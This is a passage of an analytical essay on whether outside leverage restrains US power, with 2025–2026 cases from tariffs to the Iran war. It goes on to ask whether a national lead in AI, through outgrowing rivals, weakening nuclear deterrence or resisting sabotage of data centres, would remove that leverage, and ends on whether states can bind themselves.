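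Allied unity probably did more to rule out force. An invasion would have been an attack by one NATO member on another, and would effectively have ended the alliance. Boak and colleagues report that the other members insisted Greenland was not for sale. Some American officials also worried about the damage to other goals. At home, only about one in six Americans supported trying to acquire the island, far fewer wanted to take it by force, and several Republican senators objected.

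All of this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can say with confidence which pressure mattered most. The gain from owning Greenland was also small, because the 1951 agreement already gave the American military most of what it needed there. In the earlier condition, *G* was low and *S* was potentially very high, so even a modest chance of losing the alliance should have been enough.

Together, the two cases count against the reply that norms explain restraint. The same rule of international law prohibited attacking either Venezuela or Denmark, yet the same president broke it in Venezuela's case and respected it in Denmark's less than three weeks later. He may have been following a narrower norm against attacking democracies, as Nau's argument suggests, but that norm would have been weak, since he had spent much of January threatening to break it.

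### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

The war on Iran is a harder test, because Iran had considerable leverage and the United States attacked anyway. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing the country and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aims shifted between changing the regime, ending the nuclear programme and, later, reopening the Strait of Hormuz. At one point Trump demanded unconditional surrender, according to the Gulf News article *Tehran emerged battered but showed it could weaponise oil flows*.

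Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at neighbouring states, but its most effective response was to stop most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

Military planners had known for decades that Iran might do this. The danger did not deter the attack, apparently because the leaders who ordered it expected to win quickly. According to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, Israel had optimistically predicted that killing Iran's leaders would set off protests and bring down the government. The CIA thought this farcical, but it matched Trump's own expectations. As with Iraq in 2003, deterrence depended on how much harm the attacking leaders expected, and they expected little.

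Once the cost was visible, it influenced what they would settle for. Trump called the ceasefire of April 8 a total victory, but he had made it conditional on Iran reopening the strait. Ziady's *Iran is holding the world economy hostage. Trump's truce proves its leverage* treats that condition as a tacit admission of Iran's power, and Reuters' *As Trump claims victory, Iran emerges bruised but powerful* (2026) reaches a similar view. Trump also put pressure on Iran. Clingendael reports that he tacitly threatened to use nuclear weapons on April 7, and thinks this helps explain why Iran accepted the truce.

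Talks in Pakistan failed a few days later, and Trump announced a naval blockade. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to $102 a barrel, and American drivers were paying an average of $4.13 a gallon, according to Axios' *Oil prices surge on blockade vow, failed U.S.-Iran talks* (2026). Americans use about 2.6 billion gallons of petrol a week, so each extra dollar per gallon costs them about $2.6 billion a week. The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at about $48 billion by November.

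On June 17 Trump signed an initial agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major concession from Washington. Iran also tried to use its leverage to protect its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. It delayed the follow-up talks in Switzerland by two days because it wanted the deal to include a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, according to Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026).

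But the United States sometimes refused to give way even when oil was expensive. In April, during an energy crisis, Trump rejected an Iranian offer to reopen the strait because it would have postponed talks on the nuclear programme, as Sullivan and Dlouhy reported in *Trump rejects Iran proposal, keeps Hormuz blockade in place* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the American blockade resumed.

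In August Trump called off a planned attack to pursue new talks (Al-Monitor, *Trump says new Iran talks set to start*, 2026). His administration seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait (Al-Monitor, *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on*, 2026). American approval of the war had by then fallen to its lowest point (Politis, *Oil Falls to Two-Week Low as Hormuz Talks Progress*). By late October, however, oil was above $116 and talks had stalled. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, while Washington wanted free passage and nuclear concessions (Hislop, *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116*, 2026). A month later Iran was preparing a convoy of tankers to test the blockade (Euronews, *Iran readies tanker convoy at Kharg Island to test US oil blockade*, 2026), and its shipping plan with Oman still needed formal approval.

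Iran's leverage has also weakened. Five tankers struck mines on November 30 and December 1, but Brent rose only to about $96 a barrel because Gulf shipping had largely recovered. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) also reports that Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi are expected to store more of their oil near their customers. That would reduce the harm the next closure of the Strait of Hormuz does to everyone except Iran.

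Iran therefore neither prevented nor ended the war. It did make complete victory too burdensome, and in June it got terms that Trump had ruled out in the first weeks of the war. Chatham House's *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (2026) argues that the Gulf is unlikely to return to its prewar condition. But Iran suffered much more than the United States did. Most of the thousands of dead were in Iran and Lebanon, and bombing crippled much of Iran's navy.

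### How well the pattern fits

| Case | American aim | What others could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Contain the Soviet Union and stay ahead of it | Soviet army could overrun Western Europe | No attack |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Smaller trade deficit, revenue, new deals | Investors could sell shares and bonds | Most increases paused |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Trade concessions and technology controls | China could stop American factories | Both sides retreated for a year |
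| Venezuela, January 2026 | Remove Maduro, gain access to oil | Almost nothing | Maduro seized |
| Greenland, January 2026 | Ownership of the island | Allies could end cooperation and tax American exports | Threats withdrawn |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Change of regime, end of nuclear programme | Iran could close the strait | Attack, then partial concessions and deadlock |

The pattern mostly supports the realists. The United States retreated furthest where others could do it serious harm, and acted most freely in Venezuela, where they could do least. The main exception is the decision to attack Iran, which is hard to explain by leverage alone. Realists can reply that American leaders misjudged how much harm Iran could do in return, which is probably true. But then leverage protects a country only if a potential attacker's leaders recognise it in time, and a weak state may have to suffer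 a war to show how much harm it can do.

The record fits rather poorly with the reply that long-run self-interest restrains a state. Nothing about the bond market or the strait was secret, and a far-sighted government would have considered both before it acted, but in 2025 and 2026 the retreats came after prices had moved. Greenland is a partial exception, since Trump gave up the idea of force before the alliance had broken.

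Domestic institutions played a larger part in these cases than the table shows. Foreign pressure usually reached the president through Americans, such as savers who owned shares, carmakers that could not get magnets, and drivers who could vote. The war-powers votes did not stop the war on Iran, but the price of petrol gave senators a reason to keep holding them. Closing the strait would have put much less pressure on an American president who did not need those savers, workers and voters, even if it hurt them just as much.

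These are only six cases, and five of them involve one unusually impulsive president. They are also well known because something dramatic happened, which makes it easy to choose cases that fit. If there had been twenty confrontations and leverage had made no difference, so that each had a one-in-two chance of fitting the realist pattern, about ten would have fitted by luck. An author looking for four good examples would easily have found them.

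Leverage is also easier to find in hindsight, because once a government has retreated, somebody can always point to a falling share price or a worried ally. A fairer test is what an observer would have predicted beforehand. In early January 2026 almost anyone would have said that the EU could hurt the United States more than Venezuela could, so that comparison doesn't depend on hindsight. The same observer would probably have said that Iran could do more harm than either of them in a war, but would have been wrong to expect restraint toward Iran as a result.

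We also can't see motives. Trump has said at different times that he never meant to invade Greenland and that he always planned to negotiate on tariffs, and some of this may be true. Nor do we know how many harmful plans officials quietly dropped because they thought them wrong. Such decisions would be the best evidence that norms restrain states, but we would have trouble finding them because they would leave the fewest traces.

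No case shows what happens when the other side has no leverage. The Soviet Union was strong even without an atomic bomb, and Venezuela could at least have made an occupation miserable. The cases get more discouraging as leverage falls, but the 1946 offer for Greenland suggests that behaviour toward a nearly helpless country can still vary a good deal.

### Accountability or coercion

A retreat can help outsiders without making the state more accountable to them. One way to distinguish such a retreat from accountability is to ask whether the United States would have faced the same pressure if it had been doing something admirable.

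In the tariff crisis, investors would probably have exerted the same pressure against a fair policy, since they were mainly protecting their savings. China could withhold magnets just as effectively in response to sanctions for human-rights abuses as in response to an unfair tariff. Neither the investors nor China claimed to speak for Lesotho.

Iran had a better claim to be punishing a wrong, since many international lawyers consider the attack on it illegal. It has also sued the United States at a tribunal in The Hague that the two countries set up in 1981, citing an American promise from that year not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. In the lawsuit Iran is asking an independent body to apply an agreed standard, but the pressure on Washington has come from the price of oil. Closing the strait was also an indiscriminate penalty. In March motorcyclists were queueing for petrol in Hanoi,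 though Vietnam had nothing to do with the war.

The Greenland dispute comes closest to accountability. European governments appealed to a recognized standard, Denmark's sovereignty, and tied their threatened penalties to American conduct. When Trump withdrew his threats, they set their retaliation aside. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument puts the parts of accountability into law by defining coercion, requiring a formal finding that it has occurred, and letting the EU demand that the other country repair the damage before it imposes sanctions. Successful use of the instrument against the United States would be a real example of a dominant state answering to its peers.

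But the Europeans were also defending themselves. After the raid on Caracas, most of the same governments had called for restraint and respect for international law but imposed no penalty. States that hold others to account only when they are the victims are better than none, but they don't help countries too weak to do the same for themselves.

By the standard taken from the Kunduz case, none of these retreats made the United States accountable to the people it had threatened. Greenland's 56,000 inhabitants had no way to start a process that Washington could not stop. Their government told them to store enough food, water and fuel for five days, and they waited to see how Denmark, the EU and the stock market would react.

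## Whether a lead in AI would remove the leverage of rivals and markets

In 2025 and 2026, the United States backed down mostly where foreigners could close its factories, raise its borrowing costs or end an alliance it valued. A state with much better AI than anyone else might stop needing what foreigners control, or become so powerful that nobody would dare withhold it.

### A lead large enough to dominate

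In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term describes what the actor could do, so a government could have the advantage and leave every other country alone. Republican theorists would still say that it dominated them.

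AI might produce such a lead because AI systems can do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, with 10,000 copies working day and night. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A country that was six months ahead when this began would then have a lead worth five years at the old pace. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect this think the leader could make its advantage permanent, perhaps with cyberattacks that stopped its rivals from retaliating.

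Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack or overwhelm its army with drones, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those. The difference matters a great deal to Russia and China but much less to Venezuela, which has no nuclear weapons and no ally that would use them on its behalf.

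### Growing faster than everyone else

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes a more peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country might grow until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm.

Under ordinary growth, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double every thirty years, it will still be eight times the size a century from now. Davidson argues that such a lead could widen once AI can do physical as well as mental work. A country that gets richer today can build more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. With capable robots it could, and those workers would help to produce still more.

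In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. With units chosen to keep the numbers easy, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *Y*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 60% |
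| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 96% |

Both economies grow by the same rule, and the leader pulls away only because it started larger. The formula gives the leader infinite output at *t* = 1, which is impossible, so the model can apply only before energy or materials run short.

The model also assumes that the two countries don't trade and that neither copies the other's technology. The second assumption is crucial. Suppose the follower turns its output into growth 25 percent more effectively because it can imitate what the leader had to invent. Its output is then 0.8/(1 − *t*), and the leader stays exactly 1.25 times as large. If imitation helps the follower more than that, it overtakes the leader.

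Davidson calls his post speculative, acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, and considers several objections. The first is that other countries could trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters, trading together, would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 to about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

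Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output would keep its share. If its economy was doubling every year by then, it would recover the loss in about nineteen months. The leader could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get deals that kept it ahead.

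Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Foreigners can also take apart a robot or a chip to learn how to copy it. To prevent all this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales, and they would press it not to. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by, for example, helping German engineers build robots in Germany, which could then build more robots there.

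Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, or the United States and its allies making it against authoritarian countries. The allies would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might reassure them, though Denmark might want a firmer assurance after the American threats against Greenland.

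A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest could stay ahead even after others had learned everything it knew. Davidson leaves open whether one country could take more than its share. He also does not consider war, although rivals who expected the lead to become permanent would have an obvious reason to attack.

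### Telling a head start from a lasting lead

Most early leads in a new technology shrink. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines when a lead in AI would grow instead. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, use and hardware. In the model, better AI attracts more use, which provides experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. These effects widen the lead, while imitation and construction delays counteract them.

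A simple example shows why the balance between these forces matters more than the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is 20 percent ahead, and each year profits and experience widen the gap by 30 percent of its size while copying narrows it by 40 percent. The gap then shrinks by a tenth each year, to about 7 percent after ten years. If profits and experience widen it by 50 percent instead, it grows by a tenth each year, to about 52 percent. After one year the two leads are 18 and 22 percent, and an observer might not notice the difference.

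Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both outcomes across a wide range of assumptions. AI that rapidly improves itself was enough to produce lasting dominance, but it wasn't necessary, because ordinary profits and experience could produce it more slowly. The follower could often delay or prevent this slower form of dominance if it acted early. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it, so it shows what could happen under conditions that favour the leader but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are.

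President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers considers a similar possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). The title refers to the industrial revolution, when a few countries grew much richer than the rest. The council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence but mostly presents evidence about investment and use. Between 2013 and 2024, for example, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union.

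The paper surveys forecasts that differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, too little to affect anyone's leverage much. Another study puts the gain at 20 to 45 percent. Robin Hanson estimated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45 percent a year. If the United States alone grew at that rate and everyone else at 3 percent, it would produce more than half of the world's output within four years. The council mostly leaves such AI out of its analysis. Its paper also promotes the administration's policy of American dominance in AI, so the council has some interest in presenting the lead as large.

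A country's share of world output is an imperfect guide to its power over others. Even the largest economy in history could have cities within range of a poor country's missiles, or depend on one foreign factory for a part it couldn't make. Whether others keep their leverage depends on what they can withhold or destroy.

### Nuclear retaliation

AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent by helping an attacker find the weapons or shoot them down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might locate mobile launchers on land, make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could not hide, or run a missile defence that stopped any remaining missiles. It might also deceive a government about whether an attack was under way.

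The political scientist James Fearon contends that advanced AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that the methods considered for ending it all have countermeasures that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

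A simple calculation partly supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping unharmed, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each warhead, and it could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. But the warheads might not fail independently, because a cyberattack on the system that transmits launch orders could disable all of them together.

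*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that if AI greatly accelerates science, others may find ways to defeat a country's deterrent faster than the country can change it. Its example is the Columbia-class submarine. The United States formally began building the first one in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. A country could protect itself by keeping several very different kinds of weapon, so that no single discovery exposed them all.

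Deterrence could become more dangerous before it weakened. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming attack, even if mistaken, might make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Nuclear weapons have also protected only a few countries from a few threats. Even if its missile submarines were safe from attack, China would not start a nuclear war over a tariff on Lesotho or the death of a Trinidadian fisherman.

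### Chips and minerals

American companies design most of the chips used for advanced AI, but no country can make these chips alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the goods that American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. That might seem to give the Netherlands the kind of leverage that China gets from magnets.

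Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former officials about the negotiations of 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines. The Dutch government would not have acted when it did without American pressure. Washington could also have imposed its own restrictions on the machines at any time, because they contain American technology. The former American officials gave several reasons for waiting, above all President Biden's wish for allies to cooperate voluntarily. None of them mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

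ASML also needs the United States, where a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines. Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if the leading state can't easily replace what it supplies, would lose more than the supplier from a break between them, and can't defeat the supplier by escalating. If a Dutch embargo cost the United States $200 billion a year and the Netherlands $60 billion, the United States would lose less than 1 percent of its national income, while the Dutch would lose almost 5 percent of theirs before any retaliation.

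A few interviews can't settle how much protection ASML gave the Dutch, and former officials may not admit that a small ally worried them. The Netherlands also agreed with much of what the United States wanted and never seriously threatened to stop supplying it. Still, if even ASML protected the Dutch so little, most countries with other suppliers can expect less.

AI will probably increase suppliers' leverage over the leading state before reducing it, because the more chips the state wants, the more it needs the machines that make them. Later, AI might help it design its own machines or find substitutes for scarce minerals. But the state would still have to build and maintain those machines. The light source in ASML's machines has more than 450,000 components, and engineers learn some of the maintenance only by doing it. Mines and refineries also take years to open, even if AI finds the ore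 quickly.

Suppliers can keep their leverage by improving their products faster than the leader can copy them. Using that leverage may make it end sooner, as with China's rare earths, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls it a potentially "depreciating asset".

### Customers and lenders

Foreign customers have some power over American AI companies because these companies need a lot of revenue. Brookings reports that five of them may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and large American technology companies have already changed how they behave because they want to sell in Europe.

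AI could make customers' power to refuse useless if they could not manage without the best model. Suppose the best model saves a hospital $10 million a year, and a freely available one saves it $9 million. Refusing the best model, as a protest or a bargaining tactic, would cost the hospital $1 million a year. If the free model saved only $2 million, refusing would cost $8 million. A good second-best option therefore protects customers even if they never use it. Competition among American companies also helps, unless their government forbids all of them to sell.

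Lenders and investors helped to get tariffs paused in April 2025. They would lose much of their influence if AI raised tax revenue so much that the government no longer had to borrow, or if AI companies could pay for new data centres from their own profits. For now, the companies are building so fast that outside money probably matters more than before. The Council of Economic Advisers, for example, mentions Qatar as an investor in data centres and a member of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Foreign investors would keep some influence for as long as the United States needed new money every year, but data centres they had already paid for would give them little, because they couldn't move the buildings out of the country.

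### Skilled people

The United States also depends on foreigners to build its AI. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Hendrycks and colleagues say that even a secret American project to build superintelligence would need many Chinese nationals. These people could go home, refuse the work or pass on what they know.

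AI threatens this leverage most directly, because a company that can copy its best researcher 10,000 times has less reason to sponsor visas. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the change as "turning capital into labor". A state might then need fewer foreign experts for the same reason it might need fewer of its own soldiers and officials. People would keep some bargaining power where the important knowledge isn't written down, as with ASML's engineers, or where robots are still clumsy.

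Researchers' ability to leave never protected outsiders very well. A researcher from Shanghai who leaves a California laboratory usually does so for a better job or because of visa trouble. Few would resign over a missile strike on a fishing boat, and the victims' families have no way to ask them to.

### Sabotage

Rivals could try to stop the leader before its lead became decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the great powers already deter each other in this way, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project might first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its data or software, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre.

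Large AI projects are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree on which projects are dangerous, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities.

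Their threat would have to be very reliable to deter anyone. Let *G* be the value of success to the leader, *S* the cost of a ruined project and *p* the chance that a rival ruins it. Since a ruined project also brings no gain, the leader goes ahead unless

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

If success is worth $10 trillion and the project costs $500 billion, the threat of sabotage deters a country only if *p*, the probability that sabotage stops the project, exceeds 95 percent. A rival could strengthen deterrence by threatening something more valuable than the project, but that brings the two countries closer to war. Sabotage may still work without deterring anybody if the rival destroys each new attempt.

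AI could reduce *p* by making projects harder to hack, a criticism Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If leading projects could resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which they think would be dangerously unstable. Satellites might also be unable to detect progress that came from better software. The threat would last longest if projects still needed enormous, visible buildings and each side could still get spies or inspectors inside.

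Only a handful of countries could carry out such attacks, and they would do so to stop one state from becoming too strong. China would have as much reason to sabotage an American project if the United States were generous as if it were cruel, so the threat might prevent dominance but would give the leader little reason to treat anyone better.

### Dependence on American models

The United States showed how much leverage it had over other countries while they were still looking for ways to influence it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), less than two weeks later the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic withdrew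 both models from everyone, including Americans, until July 1. The government also appears to have pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, before lifting the restrictions on both companies.

The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and few foreign organizations could have come to rely on Mythos by then. If hospitals, banks and armies had built their work around such a model for several years, a similar order could do far more harm. It would not require troops or a vote in Congress. Other countries had broken no agreed standard, so the Mythos order wasn't a penalty, and they had nowhere to appeal it.

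Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, think that what other countries should do depends on how fast AI improves and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and motive to ration access. Other countries would then need a role in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. The three recommend looking for one now, because it would be useful in nearly every other case too.

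*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using advanced AI well in their economies and governments. Leicht has also suggested that they build data centres for American companies in return for the same access that American customers get. A company with billions of dollars invested in Europe would then have its own reasons to lobby Washington against another cut-off. He estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a leading model for about $500 billion over four years, but doubts that they will. They would need American chips and probably American coding tools at first, and Washington could refuse to supply both.

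Brookings makes a less ambitious recommendation, that Japan, South Korea and Europe share computing power and research and promise to buy one another's AI systems for hospitals, power grids and factories, while continuing to work with the United States. It would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors to build AI for robots. But Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 American-designed chips. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with at most €10 billion of public money, a small sum compared with what the American companies are spending.

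These proposals differ on how middle powers should use their leverage. Leicht thinks they might have to threaten to hold back chipmaking equipment to protect a project of their own, while Brookings warns that treating such supplies as weapons would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Brookings is probably right about the danger for any one country, given what happened to the Dutch. But dependence on these supplies won't restrain Washington if it is sure that nobody will ever withhold them. A joint commitment by middle powers to respond only if the United States cut them off first would be less provocative than a general threat, and would tie the penalty to American conduct.

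Countries can also play the United States and China against each other. Kazakhstan has benefited from investment by both, though it is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). It would lose this bargaining power if either country won the AI race outright.

### The balance in December 2026

No country has a decisive strategic advantage today, but the United States has a clear lead. Its companies make the most powerful models, and Segal reports that in May 2025 the country had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, compared with China's 15 percent.

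China is nonetheless only months behind in the models themselves. One widely used list of notable models includes 40 from American organizations and 15 from Chinese ones for 2024, and 59 and 35 for 2025. China's total therefore rose from about 38 percent of the American total to 59 percent. These counts don't show which models were best, but they don't suggest that the United States is pulling further ahead. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which would matter a great deal if growth came to depend on automated factories.

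Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) discusses one of them, Kimi K3, and the competition such models create for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models handled over 45 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, by April 2026, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, so the share elsewhere may be much lower.

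Open-weight models are a partial answer to what happened in June. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall a model that a hospital in Jakarta has already downloaded. But the hospital still needs chips to run it, and China could stop its companies from publishing the next one.

American AI also depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials, which would take years to replace. So other countries still have most of the leverage they had before the AI boom, and the makers of chip equipment and memory have gained some.

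The worrying part of the argument rests on forecasts. Segal thinks middle powers will never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of money and energy and start to improve themselves rapidly. Leicht expects the gap between the best models and the open ones to widen, partly because companies will show less of their best work to outsiders. Rendall and colleagues note that others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. The evidence so far better fits the view that a lead would not last, since Chinese companies have kept pace with far less computing power. But that evidence comes from a period when people still directed most AI research, and in Sytsma's model, a lead that looks stable can start to grow when one of the forces behind it changes.

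Sytsma also found that a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small. If that is right, other countries should ask the leading state now for whatever they will want from it later, including promises about how it would use a larger lead, because they still have something to withhold if it refuses.

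## Whether a leading state can bind itself in advance

A leading state could promise today to share its AI, admit inspectors or leave weaker countries alone. If its lead then became overwhelming, the government in power at that point would have far less to fear from breaking the promise. Theorists call a state's attempt to limit its own later choices self-binding, and there is an old argument that it can't work.

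### The power to release oneself

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), that someone "bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A sovereign who makes the laws can also repeal them, so he can replace any law he finds troublesome. Since "he is free, that can be free when he will", Hobbes reasons, such a law never restrained the sovereign.

If Congress made it illegal to use AI to disable another country's power grid, a later Congress could repeal the law without that country's consent. A treaty seems more binding, because a state can't release itself from a promise it made to another. But *The Sovereign*, a modernized text of Hobbes's argument, says that agreements with no force behind them are only words. By his reasoning, a treaty would give the other country security only if someone other than the state making the promise could enforce it.

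H. L. A. Hart showed that an all-powerful lawmaker may be able to bind its successors. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he distinguishes two kinds of all-powerful lawmaker. One has continuing power, so it can change any rule at any time and can never limit its successors. The other has "self-embracing" power, which lets it give up some of its authority permanently, but only once. Hart compares them to a God who always keeps all his powers and a God who can destroy his own omnipotence. Both kinds are logically possible, and which one a country has depends on what its courts and officials accept. In Britain, they accept continuing power.

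Hart thought that even Parliament might be able to bind itself. It could pass a law requiring the engineers' union to consent to any change in engineers' pay and to any repeal of that law. Parliament could still legislate on pay, but only together with the union. A leading state could try to give a foreign body a veto in the same way.

The value of such a veto depends on who holds it. Under the Statute of Westminster of 1931, British laws would no longer extend to Canada and other self-governing Dominions without their consent. Most lawyers thought the British Parliament could still repeal this, but the judge Lord Sankey said in 1935 that the theory "has no relation to realities". Canada had its own government, courts and soldiers, and they would have ignored the repeal. In 1937 a South African court declared that "Freedom once conferred cannot be revoked", in a ruling that rejected the claim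 of a Black voter whom South Africa's parliament had just removed from the ordinary electoral roll.

Under South Africa's constitution, Parliament could remove Coloured voters, as the country called people of mixed ancestry, from the Cape voters' roll only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The government tried to remove them with ordinary majorities in 1951, but the country's highest court struck the law down. The government then nearly doubled the size of the Senate, enlarged the court and got its two-thirds in 1956. The clause gave these voters five more years on the roll, but they could not defend it themselves.

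The social theorist Jon Elster once described constitutions as precommitments, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. He later decided he had taken the comparison too seriously. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits the change partly to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that political actors want "only to bind others". Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

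Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives the example of the French constitution of 1791, which forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly imposed this rule on Louis XVI, who had threatened it with soldiers two years earlier. Similarly, a 51 percent majority can write its views into a constitution and require a 67 percent majority to remove them, which mainly restricts its opponents.

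Elster adds that a person who wants to be restrained can get outside help. For example, someone who inherits a fortune can buy a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year. A society has nothing outside itself to turn to, except international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. These bodies can do little to restrain a dominant state. The United States doesn't depend on the Fund's loans, and it has enough votes to block the Fund's most important decisions on its own.

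Seip's remark is partly good news for outsiders, though. An American party that expected to lose the next election might accept limits on the government's use of AI because it feared what its opponents would do without them. Foreigners could benefit even though the party's motive was selfish.

### A promise that power overtakes

A credible commitment is a promise others can believe because the promiser will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. The English Crown could make one after 1688 because its lenders sat in Parliament. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why states often can't. Two governments may fight even though both know a peaceful deal would leave them better off, because one is getting stronger and can't convince the other that it will respect the deal later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains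 break down when shifts in power are large and rapid.

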